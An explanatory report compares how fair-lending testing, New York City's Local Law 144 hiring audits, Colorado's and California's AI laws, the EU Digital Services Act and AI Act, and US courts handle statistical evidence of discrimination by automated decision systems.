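Federal law bans discrimination in lending by race, sex and several other characteristics, but regulators have given lenders little guidance on how to test for it. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists to find out what lenders do. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending, and almost all believed they had to test their models.

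A lender usually begins by rating each model's risk. Models used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, get the closest scrutiny. Staff check whether any input is a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for one. A former regulator described lists that label variables green if modellers may use them, yellow if they need more analysis and red if the lender forbids them. For the riskiest models, staff also compare outcomes between groups, for example by calculating the ratio of approval rates.

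Except for mortgages, lenders generally don't know their customers' race. Many estimate it by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race)

Lenders can estimate an applicant's race from surname and neighbourhood. Suppose 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White, and Black Americans are three times as likely as White Americans to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. It spread after the CFPB indicated in a white paper that lenders could use it. Lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics,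 such as disability, and an engineer said that firms weren't very interested in finding one because regulators accepted tests for race and sex.

Practice varies widely among lenders. One lender compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. Another often runs no statistical test on a model that uses ordinary credit data, partly because its staff aren't sure what they would change.

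### The search for a less discriminatory model

When a model produces a disparity, many lenders look for an alternative that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Removing one input changes little if others carry similar information, and some participants said the method no longer works for complex models. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the best. They would need to test the chosen model on new data, because some of its apparent fairness will be due to chance when it is picked from so many.

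The result of the search depends on how much performance the lender will give up. One common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference at any cut-off score between the share of defaulters and the share of reliable borrowers that a model would reject. A model that rejects 70 percent of defaulters and 20 percent of reliable borrowers at that cut-off scores 0.50. According to one participant, some modellers would refuse an alternative that scored 0.49. If the whole difference fell on reliable borrowers, that alternative would reject 21 percent of them instead of 20. The participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

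Fair-lending staff can only advise, and executives may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. Many lenders also hide demographic data, and sometimes the test results, from the people who build the models, because they fear that using race to correct a model would itself be disparate treatment. An engineer said that modellers were told to change a model but not told what was wrong with it. One lender gives its modellers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, since someone who ran it 150 times might use the results to work around the ban on demographic data.

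### What examiners add

Participants said that government examinations, more than lawsuits, drove this work. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints, but financial regulators can inspect a lender's tests even when nobody has complained. They can tell the lender to correct a weakness and start enforcement proceedings if it doesn't. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

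The interviews are good evidence that examinations lead lenders to test, but much weaker evidence that borrowers face less discrimination, because Black and colleagues did not measure loan decisions. They recruited partly through their own contacts and spoke to nobody at a small lender, and participants may have described their employers favourably. Even so, several participants said their firms put more effort into documents that would satisfy a regulator than into finding fairer models. Outsiders can't easily check this because the examinations are confidential.

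A new government can also change what examiners look for. Before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026, it announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues say this essentially ended the agency's review of possible disparate impact. The new rule does not settle whether the credit statute itself prohibits disparate impact, and they note that courts have consistently found that it does. They finished their interviews before the rule was issued, so the study can't show whether lenders have since cut back their testing.

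### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. These employers must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

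For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the city's formulas, argues that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 160 come from group A and 40 from group B, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

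### Why so few employers published an audit

Auditors and companies published only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for work. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

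The other 253 had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so of two companies using identical software, only one may need an audit. Of 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

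Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a low impact ratio would help the person suing. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that included ratios below 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why.

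### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. The second figure is higher partly because it counts audits rather than ratios. An audit reporting 14 independent ratios, each with a 5 percent chance of being below 0.8, would have a 51 percent chance of containing at least one below that level. Neither figure shows how common disparities are among hiring tools in New York, because employers largely decide what becomes public.

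Missing data make the ratios harder to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each result. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women, the group with the highest selection rate had a rate of 50 percent, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio of the two rates is 0.8. But the women's true selection rate could be as low as 27 percent, if all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, or as high as 60 percent, if all 50 were women and it selected them. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, assuming the other group's rate stays the same.

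On this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios in audits that disclosed their missing data could really be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits contained little information about the employer's own use of the tool. The rules let employers pool their data with other companies' data, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. About one report in six used test data instead of real applicants' records. In at least one of these, the scores came from a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. Audits can differ in these ways partly because the city lets auditors decide how to access a tool, what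 evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

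Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, interviews and tool demonstrations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm sells audits under the law and would benefit from stronger enforcement.

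Under Local Law 144, employers decide whether they need an audit, and the city rarely checks. The law's record therefore doesn't show what the same audits would achieve with a clearer scope and active inspection.

### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado's 2024 law would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Developers would have had to document their systems' risks and testing. Businesses using the systems would have had to assess their effects and could have shown reasonable care by running a risk-management programme.

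Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it in April, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a bill to replace the law.

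Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, describes years of negotiation between people who wanted stronger consumer protection and people who feared high costs for business. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody can say whether companies would have avoided the state or whether the duty would have reduced discrimination.

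Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains the main changes:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk management | Required of businesses using the systems | Not required |
| Discrimination a business discovers | The business must report it to the attorney general | No duty to report |
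| People who receive an adverse decision | Notice and a way to challenge it | An explanation within 30 days, and a right to correct data and seek human review |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No ban | Void |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not require any test of a system's outputs. Businesses must keep records for three years, and human review is required only as far as it is "commercially reasonable". The law also excludes advertising, search and "differentiated product recommendations" from the decisions it covers, so a shopping assistant that steers customers toward its supplier's products would generally fall outside it.

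Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. If a business can correct a violation, it normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time post. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the cases brought and the chances businesses were given to correct violations, so outsiders will be able to see how much enforcement takes place.

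Goodwin argues that businesses may test their systems anyway. Under the new law, courts divide liability for discrimination between the developer and the business using the system according to fault, and neither can pass its share to the other by contract. Each would benefit from evidence that it had been careful, though finding a bias would still carry legal risk.

### The dispute over Colorado's new rules

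Colorado's attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. In response to requests for more time, he said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

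Consumer groups made the opposite complaint. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let businesses continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

xAI's lawsuit adds further uncertainty. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that it might delay the replacement law. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date. The 2024 law also remains a political target. The FTC's July proposal on accuracy singled it out two months after its repeal (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

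### California's two approaches

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's law because they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. The business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for some tools that only assess whether someone can do a job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants this exception therefore has a reason to test its tool for accuracy and discrimination, even without being told to run an audit.

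Mills reports that California also enacted SB 813, the bill on independent checks of AI products, in 2026. Legislators can amend a bill after a committee has analysed it, so the law's requirements for companies may differ from those in the June version described earlier. The state's register of AI auditors is not due until 2029, so evidence about the results is probably years away.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

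The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks their services create, including risks to consumers and to people's right not to face discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Once a year they must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result.

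If the auditor finds a failing, it recommends a remedy, and the company has a month to adopt the remedy or explain what it will do instead. The company later publishes the audit report but can remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

These audits are broader than those in New York but less specific. No rule requires the auditor to send a chatbot matched requests or calculate a particular ratio. A company could receive a good opinion on how it manages consumer risks without anyone publishing how often its recommendations favour advertisers.

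*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The new duties start four months after a company is notified of its designation, so OpenAI has not yet had to produce an audit. The first platforms the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their first audit reports in late 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first report would appear in the spring of 2028.

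The law's rules on data access may help outside auditors more. Approved researchers can ask for a company's internal data to study risks in the EU, and the company must also give eligible researchers access to publicly available data. Shortly before the designation, OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's advertising to 31 European markets. A researcher could ask for records of which products ChatGPT recommended before and after their makers began advertising on it, which would be hard to compare from outside. It is not yet clear whether researchers will get such records, because a company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

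### The AI Act's testing duties

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about testing. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must set measures and thresholds that suit each system's purpose, then test the system against them. They must also check their data for bias, tell business customers how accurate the system is, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. The Act doesn't set a general accuracy threshold or a maximum gap between groups.

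Suppliers of hiring and credit systems normally check their own compliance. Authorities can later demand the documents, order corrections and fine the suppliers. A shopping or travel assistant would not usually count as high-risk, so these duties would do little to help detect self-serving recommendations.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Goodwin, EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the duties. There is therefore no record yet of how these tests work in practice.

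### How courts use statistics

A court can require evidence that an outside auditor would struggle to get, but the two sides may disagree about what to compare. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1977, the government accused a school district near St. Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. Over two school years, 15 of the 405 teachers it hired were Black. The Court measured the shortfall in standard deviations:

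z = (observed − np) / √[np(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of teachers hired and p is the share of qualified teachers in the area who were Black. If the area included the city of St. Louis, p was 15.4 percent and the district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers. The shortfall was 6.5 standard deviations, which chance could not plausibly explain. Without the city, p was 5.7 percent, the expected number was 23 and the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations. The Court had said earlier that year that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would cast doubt on whether a process was random. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide which comparison was right.

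In a disparate-impact case about hiring, applicants usually start by showing with statistics that a particular practice harms their group, and the employer then tries to justify the practice. In age discrimination cases the employer has an easier defence, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it only supplied the software and employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent if it performed part of their hiring for them. The ruling matters for audits because New York's law puts its duties on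 employers, which often can't see how a vendor's model works.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. She did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue. With that much data, even a trivial gap in rejection rates between age groups would be statistically significant, so the gap's size and cause would matter much more than its p-value.

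Mobley's rejections alone can't show what caused them. His lawyers would need to compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and to separate the software's recommendations from each employer's requirements. Matched applications that differ only in signs of age could help, if the system still works as it did when he applied. A Local Law 144 audit would not settle his age claim, because it covers race and sex but not age.

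### Comparing the duties

| Law | Who tests | Who checks | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fair-lending law | The lender | Government examiners | Almost nothing about the tests | Examiners can demand changes, but the lender may justify the gap |
| New York's Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | The city, mostly after complaints | A summary with selection rates and impact ratios | Nothing under this law |
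| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody has to | The attorney general | Notices, but no test results | Possible liability under discrimination law |
| EU Digital Services Act | An auditor the company hires | The European Commission | An audit report, with parts removed | The company must respond, and may face a fine |
| EU AI Act, once in force | The supplier | Usually the supplier, then the authorities | Few details of the tests | Corrections, withdrawal or a fine |

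An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to report problems. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which regulated firms and outside auditors reported false data. In one of these studies, an experiment in Gujarat, India, auditors reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned them to factories at random and paid them from a central fund. None of the laws in the table assigns auditors in this way.

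Large lenders test routinely, while few employers in New York have published an audit of their hiring software. Examinations probably explain part of the difference, as lenders themselves say. But lenders have also had decades to build their programmes and, unlike employers, can't avoid the law by deciding that their software plays only a small part in a decision.

Outsiders can read New York's audits, which is an advantage over the lenders' tests. Researchers discovered the missing data and random scores because employers had to publish their results, whereas only the bank and its examiner might know of a similar flaw in a bank's tests. None of the studies of either system measured whether fewer people lost a job or a loan because of discrimination.
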